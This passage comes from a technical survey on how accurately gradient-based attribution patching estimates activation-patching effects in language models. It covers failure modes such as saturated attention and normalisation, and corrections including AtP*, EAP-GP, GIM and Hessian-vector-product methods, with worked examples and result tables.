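| π0.5 without changed directions | 0.097 | 0.251 |

The estimates for GR00T N1.7 were excellent, so accuracy on one model does not reliably predict accuracy on another. The instructions with reversed directions, such as "left" changed to "right", explain only part of the inaccuracy for π0.5. In four layers, their measured effects were dozens of times larger than the estimates, but leaving them out improved the ranking only somewhat and hardly changed the Pearson correlation.

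The estimates for π0.5 were also too small in most layers. A uniform underestimate would not lower the correlation, so the size of the error must vary between layers or instructions. Apart from the reversed directions, the plots for the two methods still looked broadly similar across layers, so a reader glancing at them could easily have missed the problem.

### A test protocol for a new model

1. Decide what the surrogate is for, then fix the score, the baseline and the direction of patching. Use a logit difference if the task has two natural answers. Prepare at least 15 pairs of prompts, since Zhang and Wang's averages settled after 10 to 15.
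2. Compute the gap in the total. If the weights are path averages, check that the individual contributions have converged too.
3. Patch the 20 components with the largest estimates, plus 60 chosen at random from the rest. If none of the 60 has a large effect, it is likely (at 95% confidence) that no more than about 5% of the unpatched components do. In a model with 1,000 components that could still be about 50, so patch more if a missed component would matter.
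4. Report the errors, signs and rank agreement separately for each component type and layer. Plot estimates against measurements before trusting a correlation.
5. Patch random groups of 2, 10 and 50 components and compare the measured effects with the summed estimates. If the goal is a circuit, also patch everything outside it.
6. Repeat some of the patches at 10%, 25%, 50% and 100% of the full change, and note where the error exceeds what the intended use can tolerate.
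7. Run the same checks on new prompts and on a different kind of altered prompt. Where they fail, use activation patching for those layers or components.

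## Network parts and conditions that break the approximation

A failed accuracy test shows that a surrogate is wrong, but not which part of the upper network is responsible. The remedy depends on the cause. Recomputing a single operation exactly fixes some errors, while others need extra backward passes or a smaller patch.

### Saturated attention

An attention head compares a query from the current position with a key from every position it can read. Each comparison gives an attention score a, and the softmax function turns the scores into attention weights that add up to 1:

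sᵢ = exp(aᵢ) / Σₖ exp(aₖ)

Suppose an attention head reads from two positions with scores of 8 and 0. The weights are 0.9997 and 0.0003, and the derivative of the first weight, s, with respect to its score is s(1 − s) = 0.000335. If patching the first key lowers its score from 8 to −2, the gradient estimate of the drop in s is 10 × 0.000335, or about 0.003. The weight actually falls to 0.12, a drop of 0.88, so the estimate is about 260 times too small.

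Using the gradient at the other end helps in this case, because the slope at −2 gives a predicted change of 1.05. But if the score fell to −8, the curve would be nearly flat at both ends, and either gradient would give a predicted change of 0.005, although the true change is almost 1.

In *AtP*, Kramár, Lieberum and colleagues (2024) looked for such errors in Pythia-12B. One of their prompts names Barcelona and asks for the country, and the corrupted version names Beijing. They ranked the queries, keys, values and outputs of the attention heads by estimated and by measured effect. Many components with large measured effects ranked low by estimated effect, especially keys and queries, and patching these often changed the attention weights a lot. A low estimate for a key or query may therefore be wrong if patching it strongly changes the attention weights.

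Their remedy is to recompute the softmax exactly and use the gradient only for the layers above it:

estimate = Σₖ (s′ₖ − sₖ) · ∂L/∂sₖ

Here s′ₖ are the weights after the patch and L is the score being explained. If L is the first weight in the example, the gradient is (1, 0) and the estimate of −0.88 is exact.

For all queries and keys together, this takes less compute than two forward passes. Queries need only one attention computation, which combines the corrupted queries with the clean keys. For keys, changing one score leaves the ratios between the other weights unchanged, so computing the one new weight and rescaling the rest replaces a separate softmax for each patch.

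The correction accounted for most of the improvement in the Barcelona test. It does not reduce errors that arise after the attention weights, because everything after them is still linearised.

### Paths that miss the steep part

A path-averaged gradient can also handle saturation if some of its steps fall where the function changes. If the score in the example moves from 8 to −8 in five steps, a right-hand sum gives a change of 0.95, close to the true value of 0.999. If it moves from 40 to −40, all five steps fall where the function is nearly flat, and the sum gives 0.01.

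Zhang, Dong and colleagues (2025), in *EAP-GP*, examined EAP-IG with five steps on one edge of GPT-2 in the task with two names. The gradient was close to zero over the first and last fifths of the path. The output stays constant there, so an exact integral would handle these flat stretches correctly, although Zhang and colleagues regard them as a distortion of the score. In practice, the flat stretches do harm by using up some of the few steps.

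EAP-GP chooses its path with the model's help. Let D(γ) be the squared distance between the model's output at activations γ and its output at the corrupted activations. Starting from the clean activations, each step is

γⱼ₊₁ = γⱼ − ∇D(γⱼ) / ‖∇D(γⱼ)‖

This moves the activations in the direction that brings the output towards the corrupted output fastest. Dividing by the gradient's length stops the steps from shrinking where the function is flat. The method then averages the gradients of the loss at these points and multiplies the average by the total difference in activation, as EAP-IG does.

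The table gives results for GPT-2 small with 97.5% of the edges removed. The score is the share of the full model's performance that the circuit keeps.

| Method | Two names | Time | Span of years | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EAP | 56.9% | 12.6 s | 96.3% | 11.7 s |
| EAP-IG | 62.4% | 49.7 s | 97.6% | 44.3 s |
| EAP-GP | 80.1% | 232.5 s | 99.8% | 210.7 s |

The gain was large on the task with two names, but there was little left to gain on the years task or on a test of gender bias (92.7% against 90.8%). EAP-IG and EAP-GP both used five steps, but EAP-GP took nearly five times as long. EAP-IG might close part of the gap if it used more steps and ran for the same time as EAP-GP. EAP-GP's scores sometimes fell when it used more than five steps. Zhang and colleagues suggest that the gradient's direction becomes unstable near the corrupted activations.

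Like EAP-IG, EAP-GP lacks completeness, and its update rule does not guarantee that its path ends at the corrupted activations. Its scores are therefore better suited to ranking edges than to dividing a change in output among them.

### Routes that cancel

A component can affect the output directly, through the residual stream, and indirectly, through later layers that respond to it. Suppose a neuron's direct effect is +10 and a later layer's response is −9, for a total of 1. If the gradient gives the correct direct effect but overstates the response by 10%, the estimated total is 10 − 9.9 = 0.1, which is 90% too low.

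Kramár and colleagues detect this cancellation by dividing the size of the direct effect by the size of the total effect. The ratio is 10 in the example. For three neurons in Pythia-12B whose effects attribution patching had badly underestimated, the ratios were 5.35, 12.2 and 0, compared with a median of 0.77 among components that had any direct effect. The third neuron had no direct effect, so a low ratio does not rule out cancellation between two indirect routes.

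Their remedy, GradDrop, repeats the backward pass once for each of the model's L layers. Each pass blocks the gradient through one layer's contribution to the residual stream, and the component's score is

(1 / (L − 1)) · Σ |estimate with layer ℓ blocked|, summed over all layers ℓ

This method is deterministic, although they describe it as dropout. Suppose the model in the example has ten layers. Blocking the neuron's own layer gives 0, blocking the layer that responds gives 10, and blocking any of the other eight gives 0.1. The score is 10.8/9 = 1.2, so the neuron is no longer hidden.

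The score is close to the true effect of 1 by coincidence. With 30 layers it would be 0.44, and a neuron whose routes cancelled perfectly would also get a positive score. GradDrop is therefore only a way to decide which components to patch.

AtP* is attribution patching with both corrections, the recomputed softmax and GradDrop. GradDrop's extra backward passes are most worthwhile for a single pair of prompts. The cancellation tends to depend on the exact prompt, so a component missed on one pair will often show up in an average over many, provided the average uses absolute values so that opposite effects do not cancel. For datasets, Kramár and colleagues recommend the softmax correction alone for attention components and plain attribution patching for neurons.

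The effects of different parts of a single state can also cancel. Tanyel and Ayvaz prove that, to first order, the effects of patching orthogonal parts of a state add up to the effect of patching all of it. On movie reviews in Qwen2.5-0.5B, copying one learned direction of the final state moved the answer three times as far as copying the whole state, so the rest of the state must undo about two-thirds of that direction's effect. The training had rewarded a large effect, so this result shows that strongly opposed parts can exist but is weak evidence of how common they are.

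### Attention that shifts to another position

The softmax can also hide a component when no weight is close to 1. Suppose three positions have scores of 5, 5 and 0, and the head copies values of 1, 1 and 0 from them. The weights are 0.498, 0.498 and 0.003, so the head's output is 0.997. Removing the first position's score shifts nearly all its weight to the second, which has the same value, so the output falls by only 0.003. Removing both scores lowers the output to 0.

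Edin, Christensen and colleagues (2025), in *Correcting Gradient-Based Circuit Localization via Interaction-Aware Backpropagation*, call this attention self-repair and show why the gradient vanishes. With z for the output and gₖ for its derivative with respect to the attention weight sₖ, the derivative with respect to score j is

∂z/∂aⱼ = sⱼ · Σₖ sₖ(gⱼ − gₖ)

Positions with the same information have the same g, so their terms drop out. For the first position, only the third position contributes, giving 0.498 × 0.003 × 1 = 0.0017.

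This gradient correctly predicts that changing one score has almost no effect, and activation patching of that score would show the same. Recomputing the softmax exactly, as AtP* does, therefore doesn't help. The surrogate fails only when both scores change, which is likely when the patch is further down and affects several keys at once. The failure shows up as a joint effect much larger than the sum of the separate effects, in a head that attends to several positions with similar content.

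Edin and colleagues searched for such cases among the most important attention weights and found them in every input, with averages between 65 and 1,200 per input depending on the model and dataset. The counts depend on their thresholds for "similar", but in the cases they found, removing the two largest scores together consistently had a larger effect than the sum of the effects of removing each one separately.

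Their method, Gradient Interaction Modifications (GIM), divides the attention scores by a temperature of 2 before computing the softmax gradient, but does not change the forward pass. This makes the attention weights more even, so positions with different information have more influence on the gradient. In the example, the third weight rises from 0.003 to 0.039, and the gradient for the first score rises to 0.0095, nearly six times its ordinary value. Like relevance patching, GIM also freezes normalisation denominators and halves the gradients of products.

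On the MIB benchmark, GIM's average CPR was 2.13, compared with 1.56 for EAP-IG with blended inputs and 0.93 for EAP. On CMD, which penalises a circuit for outperforming the full model, GIM did only about as well as EAP-IG. Edin and colleagues suggest that GIM is better at telling helpful components from harmful ones, since the CMD test ignores the sign of the scores. GIM therefore helps mostly with finding circuits that do the task well, and less with reproducing the model's behaviour.

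To see which modification matters, they removed each in turn and ranked the words of a prompt by importance. The table shows results for yes-or-no questions. A higher score means that removing the top-ranked words hurts the prediction more.

| Model | Full GIM | Without frozen denominators | Without halved products | Without temperature |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2 2B | 0.59 | 0.37 | 0.09 | 0.53 |
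| Llama-3.2 1B | 0.69 | 0.36 | 0.45 | 0.68 |
| Llama-3.2 3B | 0.72 | 0.49 | 0.47 | 0.72 |
| Qwen-2.5 1.5B | 0.68 | 0.45 | 0.37 | 0.69 |
| Qwen-2.5 3B | 0.61 | 0.67 | 0.18 | 0.66 |

The temperature makes little difference here, so GIM's overall scores are weak evidence that correcting for shifting attention is important. A direct comparison in Llama-3.2 1B is better evidence. The adjusted gradient tracked the joint effect of removing two attention scores more closely than the ordinary gradient did. Edin and colleagues acknowledge that GIM assumes every change affects all the interacting attention scores. If a patch changes only one, the ordinary gradient is the right choice.

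### ReLU units that switch

In the running example, g(h₁, h₂) = ReLU(h₁ + h₂ − 1) + h₁·h₂, the gradient at the baseline (0, 0) is zero, so a linear approximation using that gradient misses the output's rise to 4 at (2, 1). Half of that rise comes from the ReLU, which is off at the baseline.

Switching produces a recognisable pattern of error. When the gradient is taken at h, the ReLU causes no error until it switches off, two-thirds of the way to the baseline, and the error then grows steadily. The smooth activation functions in most language models make this change more gradual but don't remove it.

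If the switching unit is the one being patched, placing the cut just above its activation function fixes the problem. For example, raising a ReLU's input from −1 to 2 raises its output from 0 to 2 and the score by 2. The score's gradient with respect to the output is 1, which predicts this change correctly, but its gradient with respect to the input is 0 at −1, which predicts no change. Kramár and colleagues patch neurons after the activation function for this reason. DeepLIFT uses a finite-difference slope to correct each ReLU above the cut separately.

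Counting the units that switch does not show how large the error will be. In *Characterizing stable regions in the residual stream of LLMs*, Janiak, Karwowski and colleagues (2024) moved the residual stream of Qwen2-0.5B in a straight line from one prompt's activations to another's. Hundreds or thousands of the 4,864 gates in the last MLP layer changed sign, yet the output typically had only one abrupt change. Most of the switches must have had small effects or offset one another.

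### Normalisation layers

Researchers had good reason to suspect that normalisation would break the approximation, and Nanda called normalisation "a particularly thorny nonlinearity". A change to any component alters the denominator and so rescales all the others. The gradient is also close to zero for changes along the residual stream vector itself.

In the earlier RMSNorm example, the activations (1, 7) have a root mean square of 5, and the score is 7/5 = 1.4. Suppose one component supplies 4 of the 7. Removing it leaves (1, 3), whose root mean square is about 2.24, so the score becomes 1.34. The score falls by only 0.06 because dividing by the smaller root mean square offsets most of the loss. Using the ordinary gradient gives a predicted drop of 0.02, and holding the denominator fixed gives a predicted drop of 0.8.

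Baroni, Schaeffer and colleagues (2025), in *Transformers Don't Need LayerNorm at Inference Time*, tested the suspicion by removing normalisation from GPT-2. They replaced the varying denominators with constants, one layer at a time, and trained the model further after each replacement so it could adapt. The final GPT-2 small had a prediction loss of 3.08 on held-out text, compared with 3.01 for a control model that had the same amount of extra training but kept its normalisation.

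They then compared attribution patching with activation patching on 480 prompts with two names, patching the residual stream before each layer, where attribution patching is known to be poor. The results looked much the same with and without normalisation. For each layer, they summed the absolute errors over token positions and subtracted the total for the model without normalisation from the total for the control, so a positive difference would mean that removing normalisation had helped. The difference averaged −0.026 over layers, with a standard deviation of 0.082.

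Removing normalisation did improve direct logit attribution, which estimates a component's direct effect on a logit by holding the final normalisation's denominator fixed. Its average error was 49% of the average effect in the original GPT-2 small and zero in the version without normalisation, where nothing nonlinear remains between the component and the logit. In an ordinary model, a simple remedy is to subtract the component from the final residual stream and recompute the last normalisation exactly.

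The experiment shows that removing normalisation is not enough to make attribution patching accurate on GPT-2's residual stream. Normalisation may still cause error in the original model, because the extra training changed other things as well. In GPT-2 medium, for instance, the vector at the first token grew to nearly ten times the length of the others before the removal, but stayed about the same length as them afterwards. The remaining parts may also have become more nonlinear to compensate. The test covers only one small model and one task.

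The result is hard to reconcile with the success of relevance patching on the same model's residual stream, because one of that method's two rules freezes denominators. Most of the gain may come from the other rule, which freezes a factor in each activation function. Applying the two rules separately to the unmodified model would show whether it does.

### Large changes and many layers

All these errors tend to grow with the size of the change, and every layer above the cut can add more. The linear approximation is good for a single layer and a small change. *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other* (2026) tests 46 randomly chosen layer Jacobians by adding a multiple α of an activation vector to the layer's input, and reports an error of around 5% for α between −0.1 and 0.1.

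Small errors can compound over many layers. If the approximation overstated the change by 5% at each of 20 layers, the final estimate would be about 2.7 times the true change. This is a pessimistic case, because real errors differ in direction and partly cancel.

*Transformer Field Theory* (2026) measures how the output responds to changes in the residual stream. It increases the size of a change and compares the response with a straight line through the origin. It also checks whether the effect of two changes together equals the sum of their separate effects. The response is approximately proportional and additive within a limited range, and deviates increasingly from both beyond it.

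Changing one prompt's activations to another's often goes outside that range. Janiak and colleagues replaced the residual stream after the first layer with 50 evenly spaced blends of two prompts' activations, and measured how far the final residual stream moved. When the prompts were similar, such as two sentences ending in "a cloud of mist" and "a cloud of dust", the final residual stream changed almost linearly. When the prompts were different, it barely moved while the blend was close to either prompt's activations, and jumped in between.

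Suppose the output is constant for the first 40% of the path, rises steadily by 1 over the next 20%, and is then constant again. The gradients at both ends predict no change, and the gradient at the midpoint predicts a change of 5. So although the midpoint gradient is very accurate for a cut just before the output, it can be less accurate than predicting no change for a cut near the bottom of the network. The path average is still exact, given enough steps.

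In 1,000 pairs of unrelated prompts, the jumps were sharper in larger models and became sharper during training. Models with random parameters were close to linear. Gradients at the end points may therefore become less reliable as models improve, although the largest model tested had 7 billion parameters. Janiak and colleagues saw similar shapes in several other model families, but not in Gemma. In Qwen2-1.5B, the jump was smoother when they blended activations after the seventh layer instead of the first, as expected if depth contributes to the sharpness.

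Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim (2026), in *Evidence for feature-specific error correction in LLMs*, found flat regions in six models with up to 9 billion parameters, including a Gemma model. They rotated the residual stream at an early layer towards a chosen direction, keeping its length fixed, and recorded the angle at which the response near the output passed a threshold. The response passed the threshold at a smaller angle for directions that represent a concept, such as gender or wealth, than for equal mixtures of two such directions. They interpret this as error correction, in which the network suppresses meaningless disturbances and lets real features through.

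To quantify the difference, they modelled the response as depending on

w₁|v₁|ᵖ + w₂|v₂|ᵖ

where v₁ and v₂ are the parts of the change along the two directions. With p = 2, no direction is special. The best fit was p ≈ 2.3 for concept directions and about 2 for random ones. The preference is real but small. For gender and wealth, with p = 2.4, an equal mixture has to be only about 6% larger than a pure direction to have the same effect, if both directions are equally sensitive.

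Individual directions differed far more from one another. By one measure of the change in the model's predictions, the most responsive had about 70 times the effect of the least responsive. The linear range along random directions is therefore a poor guide to the range along h − b, so a test should use h − b, the difference that the surrogate has to explain.

Long chains of layers also narrow the range of directions a gradient is sensitive to. *Dynamics of the Transformer Residual Stream* (Fernando and Guitchounts, 2026) computed the exact Jacobian of every layer in three language models, multiplied them together, and summarised each product by its effective rank, which is high when many directions have similar strength and low when a few dominate. In Llama 3.1 8B, the effective rank was about 436 for the last layer alone and 6.7 for all 32 layers, out of 4,096 possible directions. In OLMo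 3 7B, it was about 42 for the whole trained model and 326 before training, so the narrowing is mostly learned.

Like the stable rank, effective rank gives little weight to weak directions, so the other 4,000 or so may still have some effect. But a gradient taken near the bottom of the network will be relatively small along most of them, and a large change along one of them could act mainly through the nonlinear terms that the gradient leaves out. Such long products may also add to the noise in the Jacobian lens's early-layer readings.

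The most direct remedies are to move the cut closer to the output or to patch smaller pieces. Kramár and colleagues found that attribution patching on single neurons and attention components was only somewhat less effective when the second prompt was unrelated text. The prompts differed greatly, but each patch changed only a small part of the network's state. For whole layers or groups of layers, they recommend ordinary activation patching, which is feasible because there are few of them. If there are too many token positions to patch one by one, they suggest patching blocks of components together, then searching only the blocks with large effects.

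## Detecting and correcting the remaining error

Attribution patching fails when the gradient changes between the original and patched activations. Second derivatives describe this change, so researchers can use them to estimate and remove the error. Researchers can also measure the error exactly on a few components and assume that the others have similar errors.

### The second-order term

Let M(a) be the score as a function of the patched activations, δ the change, and φ(t) = M(a + tδ) the score part of the way along. Taylor's theorem gives

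M(a + δ) − M(a) = ∇M(a)·δ + ∫₀¹ (1 − t) φ″(t) dt

The term ∇M(a)·δ is the attribution patching estimate, so the integral is its error. By the chain rule, φ″(t) = δᵀH(a + tδ)δ, where H is the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives of M. If H were constant along the path, the integral would be exactly

½ δᵀHδ

Adding this term to the estimate gives a second-order estimate. To bound the error that is left, Zhang and Wang assume that H changes by at most L₃ per unit of distance along the path. H at a + tδ then differs from H at a by at most L₃t‖δ‖, so

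|remaining error| ≤ L₃‖δ‖³ ∫₀¹ t(1 − t) dt = L₃‖δ‖³ / 6

Halving a small change therefore divides the uncorrected error by about four and the corrected error by about eight.

With L₃ estimated from three points on each path, the bound held for 82% of combinations of attention head and prompt in GPT-2 small and 95% in Gemma-2-2B. The bound can fail because three points may miss where H changes fastest. The failures in GPT-2 small clustered in the first layer, where H changed much faster than in later layers.

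For a vector with 4,096 entries, H has about 17 million entries, but the correction needs only the Hessian-vector product (HVP) Hδ. A computer obtains it in two backward passes:

1. Compute the gradient ∇M and keep the record of how it was computed.
2. Multiply the gradient by δ, which gives a single number, and differentiate that number with respect to a.

The two-unit example uses g(h₁, h₂) = ReLU(h₁ + h₂ − 1) + h₁·h₂, whose gradient near h = (2, 1) is (1 + h₂, 1 + h₁). Moving from h to b = (0, 0) gives δ = (−2, −1), so the dot product of the gradient and δ in step 2 is −3 − h₁ − 2h₂. Its derivatives with respect to h₁ and h₂ are (−1, −2), which is Hδ. The dot product of Hδ and δ is 4, and half of that is 2.

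The correction improves the estimated change from −7 to −5, but the true change is −4. The product is now exact, so the remaining error of 1 comes from the ReLU, which switches off two-thirds of the way from h to b. Around h the ReLU is a straight line, so its second and higher derivatives are zero there, and the switch can't be detected from any derivative at h.

### Sub-steps and switches

Multi-step HVP divides the change into K equal steps and adds up the second-order estimates for each step:

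Σₖ [∇M(aₖ)·δ/K + δᵀH(aₖ)δ/(2K²)], with aₖ = a + (k/K)δ and k from 0 to K − 1

For a smooth function, the bound on the error falls as 1/K². The ReLU in the example makes progress less regular.

| Sub-steps | Estimated change (true value −4) |
|---|---|
| 1 | −5 |
| 2 | −5 |
| 3 | −4 |
| 4 | −4.25 |
| 5 | −4.4 |
| 6 | −4 |

The product is exact in every row. The ReLU's error depends on how far the step containing the switch extends past it. Three steps give the exact answer because a step boundary falls on the switch, where software usually takes the ReLU's derivative to be 0. If the derivative there were 1, the estimate would be −5. The error is never more than 3/K, so it eventually shrinks as K grows, but more slowly than for a smooth function.

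Smoothing the ReLU lets the derivatives at a point reflect a switch that is further away. *Explaining Explanations* (Janizek, Sturmfels and Lee, 2020) replaces ReLU(z) with SoftPlus, log(1 + e^(βz))/β, which approaches the ReLU as β grows. The replacement requires no retraining. With β = 1, the second-order estimate from h is −4.17. With β = 10, the bend is so sharp that the estimate is −5 again. *SmoothHess* (2023) instead averages the network's output over random noise around the input and estimates the Hessian of that average from gradients alone. The size of the full Hessian grows with the square of the number of inputs, so it is too large for ordinary photographs.

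Another approach combines approximations made at different points. The ReLU's input in the example starts at 2 and changes by −3. The tangent at 2 predicts an output of −1, while the tangent at −3 correctly predicts 0. Chen, Xu and colleagues (2026) show in *Decomposing LLM Computation with Jets* that some weighted average of two such tangents is exact for almost every input to a ReLU, but the right weights depend on which side of zero the new input falls, so a single fixed average does not work. They also warn that adding higher-order terms does not generally make the remaining error vanish.

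### Six methods on the same test

Zhang and Wang tested the correction on attention heads in GPT-2 small, Pythia-410M, Qwen2.5-1.5B, two sizes of Gemma-2 and Llama-3.1-8B. The models had to complete the sentences with two names, spans of years, and factual prompts. To corrupt the prompts, Zhang and Wang swapped the names in the first task and replaced one token with a random one in the other two. The score was the log probability of the correct token.

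The table gives the top-5 relative error (in percent), which covers the five heads with the largest measured effects. "IG" stands for integrated gradients with ten steps, computed for one head at a time. GIM adjusts gradients for attention that shifts between positions.

| Model and task | Attribution patching | HVP, 1 step | HVP, 5 steps | IG | Integrated Hessians | GIM |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
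| Pythia-410M, names | 22.3 | 47.5 | 18.0 | 17.3 | 22.2 | 34.1 |
| GPT-2 small, names | 18.1 | 12.0 | 3.0 | 3.3 | 10.2 | 54.7 |
| Gemma-2-2B, names | 16.5 | 9.1 | 6.6 | 6.6 | 10.5 | 25.7 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B, names | 14.8 | 5.7 | 2.9 | 3.2 | 8.1 | 24.8 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, names | 19.8 | 8.4 | 3.5 | – | – | 30.6 |
| Pythia-410M, years | 35.7 | 25.6 | 21.5 | 24.6 | 28.5 | 39.7 |
| GPT-2 small, years | 44.1 | 33.8 | 23.3 | 33.0 | 37.3 | 41.4 |
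| Gemma-2-2B, years | 7.4 | 0.6 | – | – | – | – |
| Llama-3.1-8B, years | 19.5 | 7.8 | 6.5 | – | – | 21.2 |
| Pythia-410M, facts | 68.7 | 65.6 | 64.4 | 63.9 | 65.9 | 75.1 |
| Gemma-2-2B, facts | 51.7 | 43.2 | 40.7 | 40.6 | 44.4 | 77.7 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B, facts | 41.6 | 35.8 | 32.1 | 32.0 | 35.5 | 63.3 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, facts | 53.2 | 50.5 | 48.7 | – | – | 71.4 |
| Gemma-2-9B, facts | 60.8 | 57.0 | 56.9 | – | – | 89.5 |

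One correction step lowered the error in thirteen of the fourteen rows, by 4% to 92%. The median reduction over all fourteen is about 26%. The paper's text reports a reduction of 72–90% in this measure, but those percentages match an appendix that gives the median error over all heads, most of which matter little. The 92% reduction, for Gemma-2-2B on the years task, is also doubtful because the task needs two-digit numbers to be single tokens and, according to a note to the table, Gemma splits them.

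In Pythia-410M on the names task, a single correction step raised the error from 22% to 47%. The activation changed so much that the curvature at the starting point poorly approximated the curvature along the rest of the path, and the correction overshot. Adding a third-order term also failed badly, but taking five smaller steps reduced the error to 18%. The paper claims that this is more accurate than integrated gradients with 35 steps (18.5%), but its table lists an error of 17.3% for integrated gradients with ten steps.

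The remaining errors on the factual prompts are surprisingly large. Integrated gradients for a single head and multi-step HVP should both converge to the effect of patching that head. For Gemma-2-2B, the two methods agree to within 0.1 percentage points, yet both are still about 41% from the measured effects. The output may change abruptly between the points they sample, or the patches and gradients may not correspond to quite the same intervention. In the second case, no amount of correction would close the gap.

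GIM did worse than plain attribution patching in twelve of the thirteen rows where it has a result. This is consistent with its design, because GIM assumes that several attention scores change together, but this test patches one head at a time.

Reducing the error improved some shortlists of top-ranked heads. In GPT-2 small on the names task, the head that detects repeated names rose from 27th place to 12th (its true rank is 7th). On the years task, the overlap between the estimated and true top five rose from 70% to 83% with five steps. The full ranking of heads hardly changed, with Kendall's τ shifting by at most 0.015 in the one-step HVP tests.

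Five-step HVP also found better circuits than EAP and EAP-IG on both MIB scores in five of six combinations of model and task. The exception was the names task in Gemma-2-2B, where EAP-IG had a CPR of 3.29 and five-step HVP had 2.15. Zhang and Wang corrected each edge separately for the MIB scores.

### Where the curvature comes from

Attribution patching's error could come from nonlinearity at the patched unit or in the network above it. Zhang and Wang tested this on neurons patched before their activation function f. For a neuron with input z, they compared the curvature of the activation function, f″(z), with the curvature of the final score with respect to z. The score's curvature was 2 to 66 times as large across three models, and the correlation between the two was only 0.04. Using f″(z) to correct the estimates gave errors above 750%. They conclude that most of the error comes from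 the downstream network, so a correction has to account for that network.

Their median errors for different types of component in Pythia-410M complicate this conclusion.

| Patched component | Attribution patching | After one-step HVP |
|---|---|---|
| Attention heads | 4.1% | 1.1% |
| Neurons, before the activation function | 35.2% | 11.7% |
| Neurons, after the activation function | 4.3% | 4.0% |
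| Residual stream | 45.4% | 13.6% |

Patching neurons after the activation function instead of before it reduces the error from 35% to 4%, although the rest of the network above is the same. For neurons, then, most of the error seems to come from the activation function after all. The chain rule explains how this can be true when the correlation is near zero. With a = f(z) for the neuron's output,

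d²M/dz² = M′(a)·f″(z) + M″(a)·f′(z)²

The activation function's curvature, f″(z), affects the score in proportion to M′(a), the slope of the score with respect to the neuron's output. This slope varies in size and sign between neurons, so f″(z) alone would correlate poorly with the total curvature even if the layers above were linear. For neurons, the layers above may matter mainly through their slope. The residual stream has no activation function, so its error has to come from the layers above.

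### The reliability score

The second-order term can also serve as a warning. Zhang and Wang define a reliability score by dividing its size by the size of the attribution patching estimate:

R = |δᵀHδ| / (2|∇M·δ|)

A score near 0 means the correction would hardly change the estimate, and a score near 1 means it could double the estimate or cancel it. Despite the score's name, a higher value means a less reliable estimate. Components with an estimate of zero are flagged automatically.

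For the two-unit example, R is 2/7, or about 0.29, just under one of the recommended thresholds, 0.3. The estimate would therefore pass even though it overstates the change by 75%. The score misses the ReLU's switch for the same reason that the correction does.

They tested the score on 3,600 measurements of heads and neurons in Pythia-410M, counting an estimate as bad if its relative error was above 50%. About 16% of the estimates were bad. At a threshold of 0.3, the score flagged 40% of all estimates and caught 89% of the bad ones, but only 36% of the flagged estimates were bad. The score is more reliable when it passes an estimate, since only about 3% of the estimates it passed were bad.

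The score detected bad estimates much better among components with larger effects. Overall, a randomly chosen bad estimate had a 70% chance of scoring higher than a randomly chosen good one. That chance rose above 97% in every model when the quarter of components with the smallest effects was excluded.

Selective correction applies the HVP only to flagged components. On the names task in GPT-2 small, a threshold of 0.1 achieved 91% of the improvement from correcting every component, with a reported 26% of the computation. A threshold of 0.3 flagged 7% of components in Pythia-410M and lowered the median error by 10%. It flagged 15% in Qwen2.5-1.5B and lowered the error by 24%, and flagged 19% in Gemma-2-2B and lowered it by 30%.

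Calculating the score already requires δᵀHδ, and correcting the estimate with that number takes one more addition. Applying the one-step correction only to selected components therefore saves almost no computation. The score is more useful for choosing which components to patch exactly or correct in several steps.

### The cost of correcting components separately

Zhang and Wang report no integrated gradients results for Llama-3.1-8B, an 8-billion-parameter model, because the method requires too much computation. The model has 1,024 attention heads, so ten steps per head take 10,240 forward and backward passes for each prompt. They estimate that each task would take 25 days on one graphics card. One-step HVP took between 2.4 and 28.7 hours on models of this size.

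Activation patching is a better alternative than second derivatives. It is exact and needs just one forward pass per head, so patching all 1,024 heads takes far less compute than integrating over them.

By the paper's own count, five-step HVP also takes as many backward passes per head as ten-step integrated gradients. It can be cheaper only if many heads share the same passes. An appendix describes how to do this: compute one HVP with δ covering every component, then split the result among them. Component i's share of the correction is

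½ δᵢHᵢᵢδᵢ + ½ Σⱼ δᵢHᵢⱼδⱼ, summed over the other components j

The sum describes interactions that occur only if the other components also change, so it does not belong in the effect of patching i alone. In the two-unit example, the gradient at h correctly predicts changes of −4 and −3 for the separate patches. The shared HVP adds 1 to each prediction, giving incorrect values of −3 and −2.

The midpoint gradient gives the same contributions, because for any quadratic function ∇g(h) + ½Hδ equals the gradient halfway between h and b. A researcher who wants contributions that add up to the total change can therefore use the midpoint gradient and avoid second derivatives. Correcting the effects of single components requires a separate HVP for each component, which takes more computation than patching it.

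### Integrated Hessians

Janizek and colleagues use second derivatives to find interactions instead of to correct an estimate. Integrated gradients gives feature i a contribution, and that contribution is itself a function of all the inputs. Applying integrated gradients to it a second time shows how much of it depends on feature j. For two different features and a baseline x′, the result is

Γᵢⱼ = (xᵢ − x′ᵢ)(xⱼ − x′ⱼ) ∫₀¹ ∫₀¹ αβ · ∂²f/∂xᵢ∂xⱼ(x′ + αβ(x − x′)) dα dβ

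The term for a feature paired with itself, Γᵢᵢ, has an extra part that contains the ordinary gradient. All the terms add up to f(x) − f(x′).

For the product h₁·h₂ at (2, 1) with a zero baseline, Γ₁₁, Γ₁₂, Γ₂₁ and Γ₂₂ are each ½. The self-terms Γ₁₁ and Γ₂₂ come entirely from the gradient part. The four terms sum to 2, the value of the product.

Interactions can reveal effects that cancel out in the contributions. Suppose a network's output is high when exactly one of two inputs is on. If the baseline has both inputs off, integrated gradients gives the same contributions when both are on as when both are off, because the output is low in either case. Integrated Hessians shows that when both are on, each has a positive effect of its own, and a negative interaction cancels these effects.

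Zhang and Wang found integrated Hessians less accurate than five-step HVP on every task where they compared them. They explain that integrated Hessians give δᵀHδ a coefficient of about ¼, whereas the correction needs ½. In the example, δᵀHδ is 4, so a coefficient of ¼ corrects only 1 of the product's error of 2. But that coefficient describes only the second-derivative part of the method, and the gradient part supplies the rest, so the full method accounts for the whole change. The comparison shows that the method's interaction terms, which were not designed to correct attribution patching, do so poorly.

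### One scale factor for all the estimates

If the estimates are all wrong in a similar way, a few exact measurements can reveal the pattern. In the simplest case, every estimate is off by the same factor. Erramilli (2026), in *Mechanistic Tomography*, tested this on a small transformer trained on artificial sequences by changing several of 32 components at once and comparing the measured effects with the sums of the gradient estimates.

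For large changes, saturation made the real effects smaller than the estimates. The estimates accounted for 82% of the variance in new measurements (R² = 0.818). Multiplying the estimates by a single fitted factor raised this to 96%, close to the 97% reached by re-estimating the effects from the measurements. Eight measurements were enough to reach 95%.

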